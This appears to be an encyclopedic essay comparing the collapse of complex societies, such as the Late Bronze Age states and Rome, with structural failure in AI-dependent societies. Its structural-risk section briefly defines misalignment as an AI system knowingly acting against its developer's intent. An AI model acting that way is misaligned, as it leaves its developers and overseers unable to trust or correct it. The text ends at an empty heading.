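# The collapse of complex societies as a precedent for structural AI failure

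## What is the collapse of a complex society, and why is it compared with AI failure?

The collapse of a complex society is a rapid and large loss of the organisation that holds it together: its government, specialised trades, long-distance exchange and sometimes writing. People usually stay in the region and keep much of their language and customs, but they live in smaller political units and supply most of their own needs. The two best-known cases are the end of the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean after about 1200 BCE and the fall of the Roman Empire in the West in the fifth century CE. A few writers have recently compared these events with a possible failure of societies that depend on artificial intelligence. The failure they have in mind would arise from the way many systems and institutions depend on one another, without anyone planning it or a hostile machine causing it.

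### Complexity and collapse

"Collapse" and "complex" both have technical senses here, which come largely from *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) by the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter. Tainter defines a society's complexity by its size, the number and distinctness of its parts, the variety of specialised roles its members fill, and the arrangements that tie these into a working whole. A band of hunter-gatherers has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations, and an industrial society may contain more than a million kinds of social position. Calling a society complex in this sense does not praise it, and a society with great poets but few specialised roles would still count as simple.

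Many complex societies also contain units that were once independent, such as villages absorbed by a kingdom or kingdoms absorbed by an empire. When the highest level of government fails, people can fall back on these older units if they can still govern themselves.

Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By "established" he means that the society had held its level, or had been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Charlemagne's empire does not meet this condition, so Tainter calls it an unsuccessful attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. By "rapid" he means within a few decades. The signs of collapse are fewer ranks and occupations, weaker central control, less trade, less information passing between the centre and the provinces, less monumental building, and less territory under any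 one government.

Conquest can happen without any of these. When Cyrus the Great of Persia took Babylon in 539 BCE, the city lost its independence, but Mesopotamia passed into a series of larger empires, and its farming, population and cities grew unevenly over the following centuries. A change of dynasty is also distinct from collapse. The Zhou replaced the Shang as rulers of China (by 1122 BCE, on Tainter's dating), and later Chinese remembered the new reign as a golden age. The Zhou did collapse in 771 BCE, when invaders from the north killed the king and sacked the capital, and China broke into warring states for about five and a half centuries. Confucius wrote during that time, and Tainter accordingly treats collapse as a political event whose effects on art and learning vary from case to case.

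Collapse is hardest to distinguish from slow decline. *Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, Chase and colleagues, 2020) points to the Ottoman and Spanish empires, which lost their power over two to three centuries. Historians can trace that decline step by step in the records, and they seldom call it collapse. Haldon and his colleagues, most of them historians and archaeologists, therefore object to the word itself. They argue that where records are thin, modern writers compress many lifetimes into a single event. They make the same argument about Rome, where raids and sackings struck only a handful of towns at any one time and most people carried on much as before. By the time the western empire had faded away, most of its inhabitants had never known it at full strength.

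Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Haldon and colleagues look at what people lived through and how they understood it, while Tainter looks at offices, trades and the reach of government. A farmer might notice little during the decades in which a state disappears. The objection about speed is sound, though. Tainter has the Roman West in steep decline from 395, when the empire split permanently in two, to 476, when the last western emperor lost his throne. Those eighty-one years are a good deal longer than "a few decades" suggests. "Rapid" therefore has to mean within a few generations, and people living through a collapse may not recognise what is happening.

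The two cases are about sixteen centuries apart. In the eastern Mediterranean, the Hittite Empire of Anatolia and Syria and most of the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece ended between roughly 1200 and 1100 BCE. Hittite written records stop, and central Anatolia had no cities for a century or more. In Greece, fire and violence destroyed one palace after another, and writing disappeared. The Roman case covers Italy, Gaul, Spain, Britain and western North Africa in the fifth century CE, where smaller kingdoms replaced imperial government. The eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, survived.

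### Structural risk

The AI side of the comparison rests on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a Lawfare essay which observed that analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses the technology to do harm, for example by faking a voice to commit fraud. In an accident, the system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In both cases, analysts focus on the last link in a chain of causes, and the remedy is to stop the person or repair the device.

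Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a technology can change people's surroundings and incentives until even careful and well-meaning people come under pressure to take harmful risks. They test for this by asking whether the level of risk would stay roughly the same if any one person or firm behaved differently. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

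For example, each shop in a small town might keep only three days' stock, because lorries come every morning and spare shelves cost rent. This is sensible, since a shopkeeper who stored a month's supply would have to charge more and would lose customers. But if a flood closes the regional warehouse for a week, the whole town is short of food by the fourth day, even though nobody misused anything and no device was faulty. If one shopkeeper had kept more stock, the town would have had only slightly more food.

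Their own historical example is the railways of 1914. According to a well-known interpretation of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. If this interpretation is right, the railways did harm while working as designed, though historians still argue over how much they mattered.

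What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also did it because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit, a pressure that better sensors would not have removed.

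Later papers keep the idea of structural risk but define the categories around it differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, divides the old accident category into "misalignment", where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and "mistakes", where it does harm without knowing that it will. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have been enough to prevent the harm. The paper leaves these risks out of its technical plan on the grounds that the remedy often lies in new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a similar category systemic risk.

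None of these schemes draws clear boundaries between its categories. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, and the Uber crash belongs in more than one. But the definitions have enough in common to provide a working definition. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many actors and systems and from the incentives they face, with no single culprit or faulty device.

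Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended by asking historians and social scientists to help study AI, since many of them spend their careers on bad outcomes that nobody wanted, such as climate change, segregation and war. The collapse of ancient societies is a natural addition to that list.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past societies broke down although no one intended that they should.
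2. The mechanisms can be named: interdependence, institutional decay, the loss of skills and the rising cost of complexity.
3. A society that depends on AI has these features already, or is acquiring them.
4. So such a society could break down in a similar way, and it would not take a hostile AI to bring this about.

Raiders burned towns, and Roman generals fought one another for the throne, but they wanted plunder, land or power. This violence is consistent with Premise 1, which is only that none of them was trying to end long-distance trade or make writing disappear.

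Premise 2 requires more than a list of disasters. Roman (2023) points out in *Theories and Models* that droughts, invaders and class conflict had troubled these societies many times before, and that they had usually responded by building more organisation. The Minoans of Crete, for example, rebuilt their palaces after repeated earthquakes. An explanation therefore has to show why a society that had absorbed such shocks for centuries failed to absorb the last one. Roman looks for the answer in feedback between problems that make one another worse. A state that loses a province also loses that province's taxes, so it can pay fewer soldiers and has more trouble holding the next province. Tainter instead proposes that the returns on complexity itself decline.

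In premise 3, a society depends on AI if its essential services could not run at their usual level when its AI systems failed or were withdrawn. Such dependence is easy to overlook while everything works. Tainter quotes Stanley Casson, who was in Istanbul in 1918 just after Turkish authority had disintegrated. The electricity came and went, abandoned trams littered the streets, no trains ran, the drains had failed, the water was unsafe, and much of the police force had turned to banditry. By Casson's account, the civil authorities had stopped working only about three weeks earlier. Societies could come to depend on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by using other software, much as Istanbul had depended on those authorities. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), when agents take over work from people, they tend to act faster and, because they have had similar training,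 more alike, and people no longer take part. The same study describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. The premise is about exposure to such risks, so it can hold even if no large structural harm has happened yet. It also allows for slower routes to harm, such as gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

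The conclusion is only that a breakdown of this kind is a real possibility, with no date or probability attached. How strongly the argument supports this depends on whether the mechanisms in premise 2 caused the ancient breakdowns or merely accompanied them, and on whether those mechanisms work the same way when some of the parts are software.

A separate version of the argument relies on a base rate instead of mechanisms. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate. If *n* societies resembled ours in the relevant respects, and *k* of them collapsed within some period, then *k*/*n* is a first guess at our own chances over a period of the same length. Advocates of this version point out that many complex societies have broken down without anyone planning it, while no machine has ever seized power. They conclude that someone who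 assigns structural failure, say, a tenth of the total risk from AI should assign it a larger share. This conclusion concerns only proportions, so a person could accept it whether they think the total risk is high or low.

Evidence for a base rate of collapse begins with surveys such as Tainter's. He calls collapse "a recurrent feature of human societies" and sketches cases under eighteen headings, from Zhou China to the Ik, a small and famine-stricken people of northern Uganda. He stopped adding cases when more seemed redundant. His survey can help count the societies that collapsed (*k*), but a base rate also needs the total number of societies (*n*), including those that survived. Estimates based on age alone are of little use, as Roman shows with a calculation by J. R. Gott. Gott assumed only that we are not observing humanity at a special moment, and he concluded with 95% confidence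 that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

### Who draws the comparison

Writers have long used fallen civilisations to warn about the present, as Guy Middleton describes in *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of his book *Understanding Collapse* (2017). One of his examples is the environmentalist Lester Brown, who compared today's rising carbon dioxide with the salt-poisoned fields of Sumer and the eroded soils of the Maya. Comparisons with AI failure use past collapses in the same way, and they are opinion, not historical research.

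One version of the comparison, found in posts on online forums about AI risk, centres on social cohesion. In 1377 Ibn Khaldun explained the rise and fall of ruling powers by *asabiyyah*, which Roman defines as social cohesion and unity. In the forum version, existing AI systems weaken this cohesion. Social media feeds tuned to change people's behaviour worsen political quarrels, and machine-written scams make strangers harder to trust. The result could be hyperinflation, civil war or a steep fall in life expectancy, well before anyone builds a machine more capable than people. This version explicitly uses the record of fallen empires as a base rate for the collapse of the United States and its allies.

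In two opinion essays for Arab News, Rafael Hernandez de Santiago, a Spanish commentator who lives in Saudi Arabia, bases the comparison on interdependence. Bronze Age states needed copper and tin, which often came from far away. Today's states need advanced chips, computing capacity, energy and data, and a handful of suppliers control much of this. The trade that made the ancient palaces rich also gave disruptions more ways to spread. His main fear is a cascade, in which each part that fails removes support from others. For example, a cyberattack could cut communications, which would disrupt transport and energy, and a financial shock could make everything worse. He adds that readers should not take the analogy literally, and that AI will not cause a second Bronze Age collapse.

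His other essay, also in Arab News, is about the pace of government. A company can put an AI system to work within months, while a law to regulate it may take years. He concludes from the Bronze Age that a civilisation becomes vulnerable when "its systems become more complex than its capacity to govern them".

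## Why would complexity itself make a society fail?

Most explanations of a collapse name one outside shock or internal failure, such as a drought, an invasion or a corrupt ruling class. Tainter sorts the explanations he found into eleven groups and considers nearly all of them incomplete. His own theory is that the organisation people build to deal with their problems uses more and more of their resources, until too little is left to deal with the next problem.

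### Why a single shock is not enough

Complex societies usually recover from disasters, as the Minoans did when they rebuilt after earthquakes. Tainter concludes that a society that collapses after a disaster must already have weakened, unless the disaster was enormous.

Archaeologists have blamed the eruption of Thera, a volcanic island in the Aegean, for the end of Minoan Crete, but by the dates he uses, the eruption came about fifty years before the destruction there. He also points out that the eruption of Krakatoa in the late nineteenth century brought down no complex society, and neither did the potato blight of 1845, which killed or drove abroad a large share of the Irish population.

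Tainter's Irish and Krakatoa examples are weaker than he suggests. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom and Krakatoa lay in a Dutch colony, so in both places a larger state, most of it untouched by the disaster, went on governing. An isolated kingdom would have had no such support. Tainter also rejects explanations that rely on several misfortunes coinciding, because coincidence gives no basis for a general theory. That may be a good reason for a theorist to seek another explanation, but it doesn't show that coincidences never destroyed a state.

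### How solving problems uses up reserves

The theory starts from four propositions: societies are organisations for solving problems; they need energy to keep going; greater complexity requires more resources per person; and as a society puts more resources into complexity, the marginal return (the extra benefit from one more unit of resources) often eventually begins to fall.

Suppose a valley's fields no longer feed its people, so they dig a canal. The valley now has more food, but it needs officials to plan the canal, share out the water and settle quarrels over it, and everyone else has to feed those officials through a tax. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, counts what such arrangements require in energy, labour, money and time, and observes that before fossil fuels they mostly meant harder work. He thinks people accept complexity because it usually solves the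 problem, but dislike the extra work. When the anthropologist Richard Lee studied the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, they needed only about two and a half days a week to get their food and spent their spare time at leisure.

People try the easiest solutions first. A valley's first canal follows the slope of the land, but a later one may have to go through rock. Farming also shows diminishing returns to labour. In northern Greece, an hour of labour produced about fifteen times as much on land worked for 200 hours per hectare a year as on land worked for 2,000 hours. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers fed their cows better, kept them cleaner and milked them through the winter. Each cow gave about 50% more milk, but the milk produced per hour of work fell by 17.5%.

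Tainter's figures on administration come from C. Northcote Parkinson, a British writer who satirized growing bureaucracies. By Parkinson's count, the Royal Navy shrank from 542 ships in 1914 to 114 in 1967, while the Admiralty's officials and clerks increased from 4,366 to 33,574. These figures are weaker evidence than the farming ones because they show how many staff the Admiralty had but little about what it achieved, and a modern warship may well need more planning and supply than one built in 1914.

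Tainter argues that societies struggle to stop at a comfortable level of complexity because new problems keep arriving, and that much of the extra effort only restores what people had before. When food runs short, hunter-gatherers can scatter, but a crowded farming population usually cannot, so it has to become more organised.

The surplus that once filled granaries and treasuries then goes on running costs, and the rulers have to meet the next emergency out of the year's ordinary income. Even if they succeed, they have fewer resources for the one after. Tainter (2014), in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, therefore argues that a society needs spare problem-solving capacity to be resilient. His favourite illustration is Rome, which survived worse disasters in its war with Hannibal in the late third century BCE than the defeat at Hadrianople in 378 CE that gravely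 weakened it. He argues that once the reserve is small, a shock too large for it will eventually come.

A society can also fail because its members stop supporting it. When taxes rise while roads and canals decay, people in a province or village may conclude that they would do better alone. Peasants seldom revolt without allies from other classes, but they can stop caring whether the state survives, and the rich landowners and merchants who pay for it may come to feel the same. Tainter therefore regards collapse as a way of economising. Many of the people who grow the food may be better off afterwards, even if administrators and later admirers of their buildings see the collapse as a catastrophe.

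Collapse is not inevitable on this account, because a new source of energy can raise the returns on complexity again, as coal did for England. People there adopted coal reluctantly because it was dirtier than wood and cost more to obtain and transport. Ancient rulers had few such sources and usually turned to conquest. Conquest brought plunder at first, but the cost of garrisons and governors continued for centuries, so it postponed the problem and left a larger territory exposed to it.

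### The curve in numbers

Tainter draws his argument as a curve of the benefits of complexity against its level. The benefits rise steeply at first, then more slowly, until they peak and fall. A society far past the peak gets no more from its complexity than it once got at a much lower level.

Let *C* be what a society spends on complexity each year and *B* the yearly benefit, in the same units. The function *B* = 4*C* − 0.01*C*² gives the right-hand part of this shape. It is illustrative, and no one has fitted it to a real society.

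| Cost of complexity (*C*) | Benefit (*B*) | Left over (*B* − *C*) | Left over after a shock costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 150 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | −50 |

Raising annual spending on complexity from 100 to 200 brings another 100 in benefits, so the society breaks even on the change. Raising it from 200 to 300 reduces benefits by 100. The society can cover a shock of 50 from its surplus when it spends 100 or 200, but not when it spends 300. If its people then fall back from 300 to 100, they still receive benefits of 300 and save 200 a year.

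This example is also a problem for Tainter's theory, which dates a society's growing vulnerability from the point where marginal returns begin to fall. Here they fall from the start, yet the amount left over keeps growing until *C* reaches 150, where it is 225, and stays above 50 until *C* is about 282. For most of that range, the society could easily absorb the shock. Falling returns are therefore not enough to show that failure is near. We would also need to know how much is left over and how large the shocks are.

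The curve also doesn't show what benefits would have been without the added spending. Suppose the society spends 100 and receives benefits of 300, when a new enemy appears who would carry off 150 a year. It spends another 50 on soldiers and keeps its 300. On the graph, costs have risen by 50 and benefits have not changed, so the soldiers seem to have returned nothing. But without them benefits would have fallen to 150, so they were worth three times their cost. Dismissing them would restore the old position only if the enemy had gone away or smaller communities could defend themselves more cheaply. Tainter believes that the Germanic kingdoms that replaced the empire in the Roman West did deal with similar attacks at lower cost. But his argument that a simpler order is cheaper depends on that being true in each case, and the shape of the curve cannot establish it.

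### Are the returns on research falling?

Tainter drew on data about modern research, which is far better documented than any ancient government. The figures he used showed that American industrial research staff grew 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, while corporate patents rose by only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. Fritz Machlup, the economist who had compiled many of the older statistics, cautioned that military research seldom leads to patents and that inventors may have become less inclined to apply for them. Tainter answered that patents had been falling relative to the number of scientists and engineers since 1900, long before the large military programmes.

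His figures for medicine are less convincing. In 1930 the United States spent 3.3% of its national product on health and had a life expectancy of 59.7 years. In 1982 it spent 10.5% and life expectancy was 74.5 years. He divides years of life by the share of national product and finds that the productivity of health care fell by more than 57%. But people would live for decades with no health system, and he counts those decades as a product of medicine. As spending rises, he divides the same decades by a larger number, so the ratio would fall steeply even if every extra dollar bought as much additional life as the one before.

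Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter returned to patents in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010). They found that patents per inventor in American records fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while the teams behind each patent grew. The theory predicts this pattern if easy inventions come first and harder ones need more specialists. But the pattern would also appear if larger teams were producing fewer but better patents, because a simple count gives trivial and important patents equal weight.

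Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by not using patents for their main results. They measure research productivity by taking the growth rate of something research is meant to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the output of the whole economy, and dividing it by the amount of research that went into it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had not sped up, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every thirteen years. They also found that research productivity had fallen in medicine and in work on crop yields.

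This is good evidence that research takes more and more effort to sustain a given rate of growth. But it measures researchers' productivity by the growth rate, and two per cent growth adds 2 to an economy of 100 and 20 to an economy of 1,000. A researcher who adds as much as her predecessor did will seem less productive if the economy has grown in the meantime. The extra researchers also brought real gains, and the United States became much richer over the period. On Tainter's curve, this would put research where benefits still rise with effort, far from the point where more spending makes things worse. The figures also describe research from before AI systems did much of it.

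### What the formal models add

Two groups of modellers have turned the theory into equations. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) models a society much like a food chain. Natural resources feed the economy, the economy feeds a bureaucracy, and pollution builds up as energy passes along the chain. In the model, decline is unavoidable if the resources do not renew themselves.

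That result depends heavily on the assumption about resources. A chain that feeds on a finite stock must eventually run down, with or without a bureaucracy, and Tainter had judged resource depletion an incomplete explanation of collapse. More interestingly, cutting the bureaucracy does not bring the earlier conditions back. In the worked example, people who fell from 300 to 100 recovered everything they had once enjoyed at 100, but in this model they would not, because the resources that had supported the earlier society would be gone. Bardi and colleagues compare their curves with data on the Roman Empire and on a fishery, but the comparisons are rough and provide little evidence that the mechanism is right.

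Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, leave depletion out and model administration directly. Their society has 400 members, each standing for something like a family line, with random ties between them. Everyone starts as a labourer. A labourer with a tie to at least one administrator works more efficiently, and administrators themselves produce nothing. Total output is

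*E* = *R*(*N*<sub>L</sub> + *N*<sub>C</sub><sup>φ</sup>)

where *N*<sub>L</sub> is the number of labourers working on their own, *N*<sub>C</sub> the number with an administrator, and φ a figure slightly above 1 that expresses how much administrators help. *R* stands for luck. It varies between 0 and 1, is usually close to 1, and now and then drops sharply. Whenever output per head falls below what the society needs, one more labourer becomes an administrator.

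Adding administrators works well at first. In the main example, where φ is 1.05, ten administrators with ties to everyone else would raise output in a perfect year from 400 to about 526. But each new administrator reaches fewer people who still lack one, and leaves one fewer person producing. Once there are 100 administrators, the other 300 members can produce slightly less than 400 even in a perfect year. If the society needs 400, as in the example, it then falls short every year and adds another administrator each time, until no one is left to produce anything.

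The falling returns emerge fairly naturally from the network, but the collapse depends on two further rules that the modellers put in by hand. First, members of this society keep appointing administrators after the appointments have begun to do harm, and no administrator ever becomes a labourer again. Second, their needs are set so high that labourers without administrators always fall short, which starts the process at once. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge the one-way rule as a limitation, but defend it by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely solve problems by becoming simpler, and evidence that power structures are easier to create than to remove. The model is informative if the rule is true of real governments, but it cannot show whether it is.

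They then relax it by letting members switch roles at random. The drift towards a society of administrators usually stops if an average of at least one of the 400 members switches at each step. Much lower rates can make things worse, because early switches mostly turn labourers into administrators. The modellers count a society as having collapsed only when production stops altogether, so a society can survive while producing far less than it needs. In a run where each member had a 2% chance of switching at each step, the society settled with slightly more than half its members in administration and produced about half the energy it was supposed to need.

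Schunck and colleagues also compare their results with a model by Guzmán and colleagues (2018), in which the size of the warrior class depends on the food available. In that model, collapse becomes rarer once societies are complex and farm intensively. The risk that complexity leads to collapse therefore depends largely on whether an administration can outgrow the economy that supports it.

### Can anyone test the theory?

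Tainter acknowledges that he cannot test his theory with numbers, because no ancient society that collapsed kept the necessary records. Instead, he asks whether the theory helps make sense of three cases: the Roman West, the Maya of the southern lowlands, and the communities around Chaco Canyon in the American Southwest.

The Chaco case shows both the appeal and the weakness of this method. The communities of the San Juan Basin belonged to a regional system that evened out good and bad harvests between places with different conditions. As more communities joined, they added less variety, so the system protected everyone less well. At about the same time, its leaders began a large building programme. When a severe drought came, the people abandoned the system. This account is plausible and fits the curve, but Tainter could identify the turning point because he already knew that the system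 had collapsed. Someone at Chaco who saw the returns falling could not have told a temporary decline from the start of a collapse.

Tainter's theory also easily absorbs competing explanations. He lists four ways in which marginal returns can decline, and one is that benefits fall while costs stay the same. A drought that ruins the harvest has this effect, because the same government now delivers less. So drought becomes an example of his theory instead of a rival explanation. Tainter regards this as a merit. But the main exception he offers is nuclear war, and the merit would be greater if he could name other kinds of decline that the theory doesn't cover.

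A proper test of Tainter's theory would need a measure of complexity that does not depend on whether the society collapsed. Researchers could count offices, occupations or laws, or measure the share of people who do not grow food, but these need not rise and fall together, and Schunck and colleagues describe the evidence on how complexity changes over time as scarce. The benefits of complexity are even harder to measure, because they include security and justice as well as grain. Tainter's figures for American research, education and health, which run to about 1980, show falling returns, though he said these did not put any society in immediate danger. The United States has not collapsed since, so a society can last for decades with falling returns. This does not refute Tainter, because new energy or competition between states could hold off a collapse.

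### Who pays and who benefits

The curve combines everyone's costs and benefits, but the people who decide to add complexity are often not the people who bear its costs. In the worked example, suppose that a small ruling class bears a tenth of the costs and that its benefits grow with the state, from 50 at the first level to 100 at the second and 150 at the third. The rulers' net gain rises from 40 to 80 to 120, while everyone else goes from a gain of 160 to a gain of 120 and then a loss of 120. The totals are still 200, 200 and 0, but the rulers have a strong reason to keep adding complexity until its costs reach 300, even without an endless supply of new problems.

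Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, builds a rival theory on this kind of conflict in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls a hierarchy that rules through violence and control over resources a "Goliath". He argues that such hierarchies grew where would-be rulers could seize and store food such as grain, where a few people could monopolise the best weapons, and where deserts, seas or mountains made it hard for everyone else to leave. The rulers then take more and more from the population and the land. Inequality widens, ordinary people become poorer and less healthy, members of the elite fight one another for position, and a small group makes bad decisions that no one can correct. This extraction weakens the society, and a war, an epidemic or a change in the climate then brings it down.

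Kemp and Tainter agree that a society's underlying weakness matters more than the final shock, and that ordinary people may gain when a state falls. They disagree about the source of the weakness. Tainter argues that even a fair and well-run society could fail, because its solutions would keep requiring more resources. Kemp attributes the weakness to who controls the organisation and what they take from it.

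Tainter had considered explanations of this kind in 1988 and judged them inadequate. In his view, exploitation is a normal consequence of having social classes, and bad government is a normal consequence of having government. Since both are nearly always present, they cannot by themselves explain something as rare as collapse. If the Roman elite was already corrupt and greedy in the first century BCE, he asks, why did the western empire last until the fifth century CE? He adds that rulers have a selfish reason to look after the subjects they live off, so when they fail to do so, what changed also needs explaining.

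This counts against the claim that greed alone brings states down, but it is less effective against Kemp, who argues that extraction builds up over time. Tainter himself argues similarly that peasants may put up with heavy taxes for centuries and become restless when what they receive in return declines. If a trend in returns can explain why a long-standing burden becomes intolerable, so can a trend in inequality. A ruling class also does not always look after its subjects as a single prudent owner would, because each landowner gains by taking a little more and shares the damage with all the others.

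The network model does not show which of the two accounts is right. Its administrators live off other people's work and never give up their posts, which describes Kemp's elites at least as well as Tainter's problem-solvers. Schunck and colleagues note the resemblance to an earlier model in which an elite that consumes more than commoners drives a society towards collapse. Testing the theories against each other would require comparing societies of similar complexity but different inequality, to see whether the more equal ones lasted longer or recovered better from shocks of the same size. If they did not, that would be evidence against Kemp's account. If equality explained most of the difference in outcomes, the rising burden of complexity would explain much less than Tainter claims.

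## What brought down the states of the Late Bronze Age?

The end of the Late Bronze Age is a good test of Tainter and Kemp's shared view that underlying weakness matters more than the final shock. Several states of the eastern Mediterranean disappeared within a few decades of 1200 BCE, while some of their closest trading partners survived. Historians have blamed migration, raids, political struggles, inequality, drought, earthquakes and disease. Knapp and Manning (2016) point out in *Crisis in Context* that no single explanation has accounted for all the changes, some of which came at different times in different places.

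### Palaces, metals and letters

The great powers of the Late Bronze Age were Egypt, the Hittite Empire, Assyria and Babylonia. Their smaller partners included the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece, the towns of Cyprus, the cities of Canaan on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, and Ugarit, a busy port in what is now Syria. Many of these states had a palace economy, in which officials collected crops and other goods, stored them centrally and distributed them as the ruler directed.

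The states of the Late Bronze Age all used bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin, and few had both metals in their own territory. The copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia, according to Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues (2024) in *Are civilizations destined to collapse?*. One of those colleagues, the archaeologist Eric Cline, had already found evidence of at least 175 exchanges between 28 states, including royal marriages and military aid as well as trade. A merchant ship that sank off Uluburun, on the Turkish coast, carried copper, tin, raw glass, grain, fruit, spices and perfume ingredients. Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues (2025) trace its cargo to at least seven states in *Navigating the precipice*. They add that trade in food allowed towns to grow beyond what their own land could feed, because imports could make up for a bad harvest.

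Kings also depended on one another politically. The Amarna letters, clay tablets from Egypt, preserve the pharaohs' correspondence with neighbouring rulers. Early in the thirteenth century BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites fought the largest battle of the age at Kadesh in Syria, and later made peace by treaty.

### The order of events

Archaeologists know which states fell, but they are much less sure of the order of events. The last known Hittite king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne around 1207 BCE and claimed victories over Cyprus and several rivals in Anatolia. Excavations now indicate that the royal administration emptied his capital, Hattusa, and left for unknown reasons before the city burned. Scholars had long believed that attackers destroyed it.

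Ugarit had a more violent end. Letters survive between its last king, the last Hittite king and the Hittite viceroy at Carchemish, a city on the Euphrates. Despite famine, Ugarit kept functioning normally until unknown attackers destroyed it, and its people never returned.

The palaces in Greece fell over several decades. An earthquake struck Mycenae around 1250 BCE and its people rebuilt, but fires ruined the site around 1190. Another earthquake hit Tiryns around 1200, and Pylos burned around 1180. Scribes at Pylos had listed watchers guarding the coast but did not record what the threat was. People stayed at Tiryns and probably elsewhere, but nobody built new palaces. The office of supreme ruler, the *wanax*, disappeared, and so did Linear B, the script of the palace clerks.

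Egypt fought off its attackers. Late in the thirteenth century the pharaoh Merneptah fought the Libyans and several allied peoples, and Ramesses III later defeated another coalition on land and in the Nile Delta. Modern historians call the Libyans' allies and the later coalition the Sea Peoples. An inscription of Ramesses III, dated to 1188 or 1177 BCE depending on the chronology, lists the Hittites among the states that the Sea Peoples had destroyed before they reached Egypt. The wars nearly bankrupted his treasury, and over about a century Egypt gave up control of southern Canaan.

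### Drought in the Hittite heartland

The best-dated evidence for any of the proposed causes comes from juniper timbers at Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) examined them in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*. Junipers in this region grow less when late spring and summer are dry, so a narrow ring suggests drought.

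The team used modern weather records from nearby Polatlı to decide how narrow a ring had to be. Between 1929 and 2009, 6.25% of years there brought less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals. They then looked for the narrowest 6.25% of rings in the ancient wood, after correcting for the age of the trees. Between about 1270 and 1135 BCE, where they had the most wood, consecutive years with rings this narrow occurred only once, from 1198 to 1196 (the whole sequence may be off by up to three years). Six to eight of the twelve years from 1198 to 1187 also fell in the driest fifth.

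A second test measured the proportion of heavy to light carbon in the wood, which changes when a tree is short of water and closes the pores in its leaves. Samples from four of the Gordion trees indicated dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192 BCE, with a spike around 1195. Because this method does not depend on ring width, its agreement with the ring evidence makes it unlikely that insects or crowding caused the poor growth.

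Cline (2023) observes in *Tree Rings, Drought, and the Collapse of the Hittite Empire* that farmers in dry regions store enough grain to survive an occasional failed harvest, but after a second or third consecutive failure they may have to eat the seed they need for planting. The Hittite capital, Hattusa, also lay far from the sea, and no one could carry enough grain overland to replace a harvest. The state collected much of its tax in grain, so hunger would have cut its income just as its people most needed help.

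Manning and colleagues say they cannot prove the drought caused the collapse, and the match in timing could be luck. The 701 years they analysed include three runs of extremely dry years (1494–1492, 1198–1196 and 871–869 BCE). If these had fallen at random, the chance of finding one in any given twenty-year period would be about 1 in 12. That is low enough to take the drought seriously, but it is far from proof. Cline is more confident and says drought was probably the main force behind many of the problems of the time, alongside invasion, rebellion, earthquakes and perhaps disease.

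Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang, climate scientists at Stockholm University, have tried to explain how such severe droughts arose. Their study in *Science Advances* (July 2026) used a computer model that divides the planet into cells about 125 kilometres across and calculates each cell's climate for every month over thousands of years (Quinlan, 2026, *What 'The Odyssey' can teach us about climate chaos*). According to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations*, slow changes in the Earth's orbit dried the region. The worst droughts came when several shorter natural cycles in the Atlantic Ocean and the atmosphere reached their dry phases together.

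This makes a severe drought physically plausible but does not date it closely. McCall, in *Severe Droughts May Have Helped Drive the Late Bronze Age Collapse*, reports that the worst droughts in the simulation fall between 1400 and 900 BCE, a span of five centuries. The effects also varied by region. Climate Ages' *How Did Climate Shape the World Behind The Odyssey?*, a summary of the study, reports that cooler weather in the Balkans and parts of Anatolia reduced evaporation and sometimes made up for the missing rain, while the eastern coast stayed dry. The results also depend on the model. Power and Zhang (2025), in *Climate variability and the Late Bronze Age collapse in the Peloponnese*, compared three simulations and found long droughts in two of them but hardly any change in the third. They trust the two that show drought because these have finer detail and fit the cave and lake records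 better. The tree rings remain the stronger evidence for drought in particular years, but they come from one part of Anatolia.

### Invaders, earthquakes and revolts

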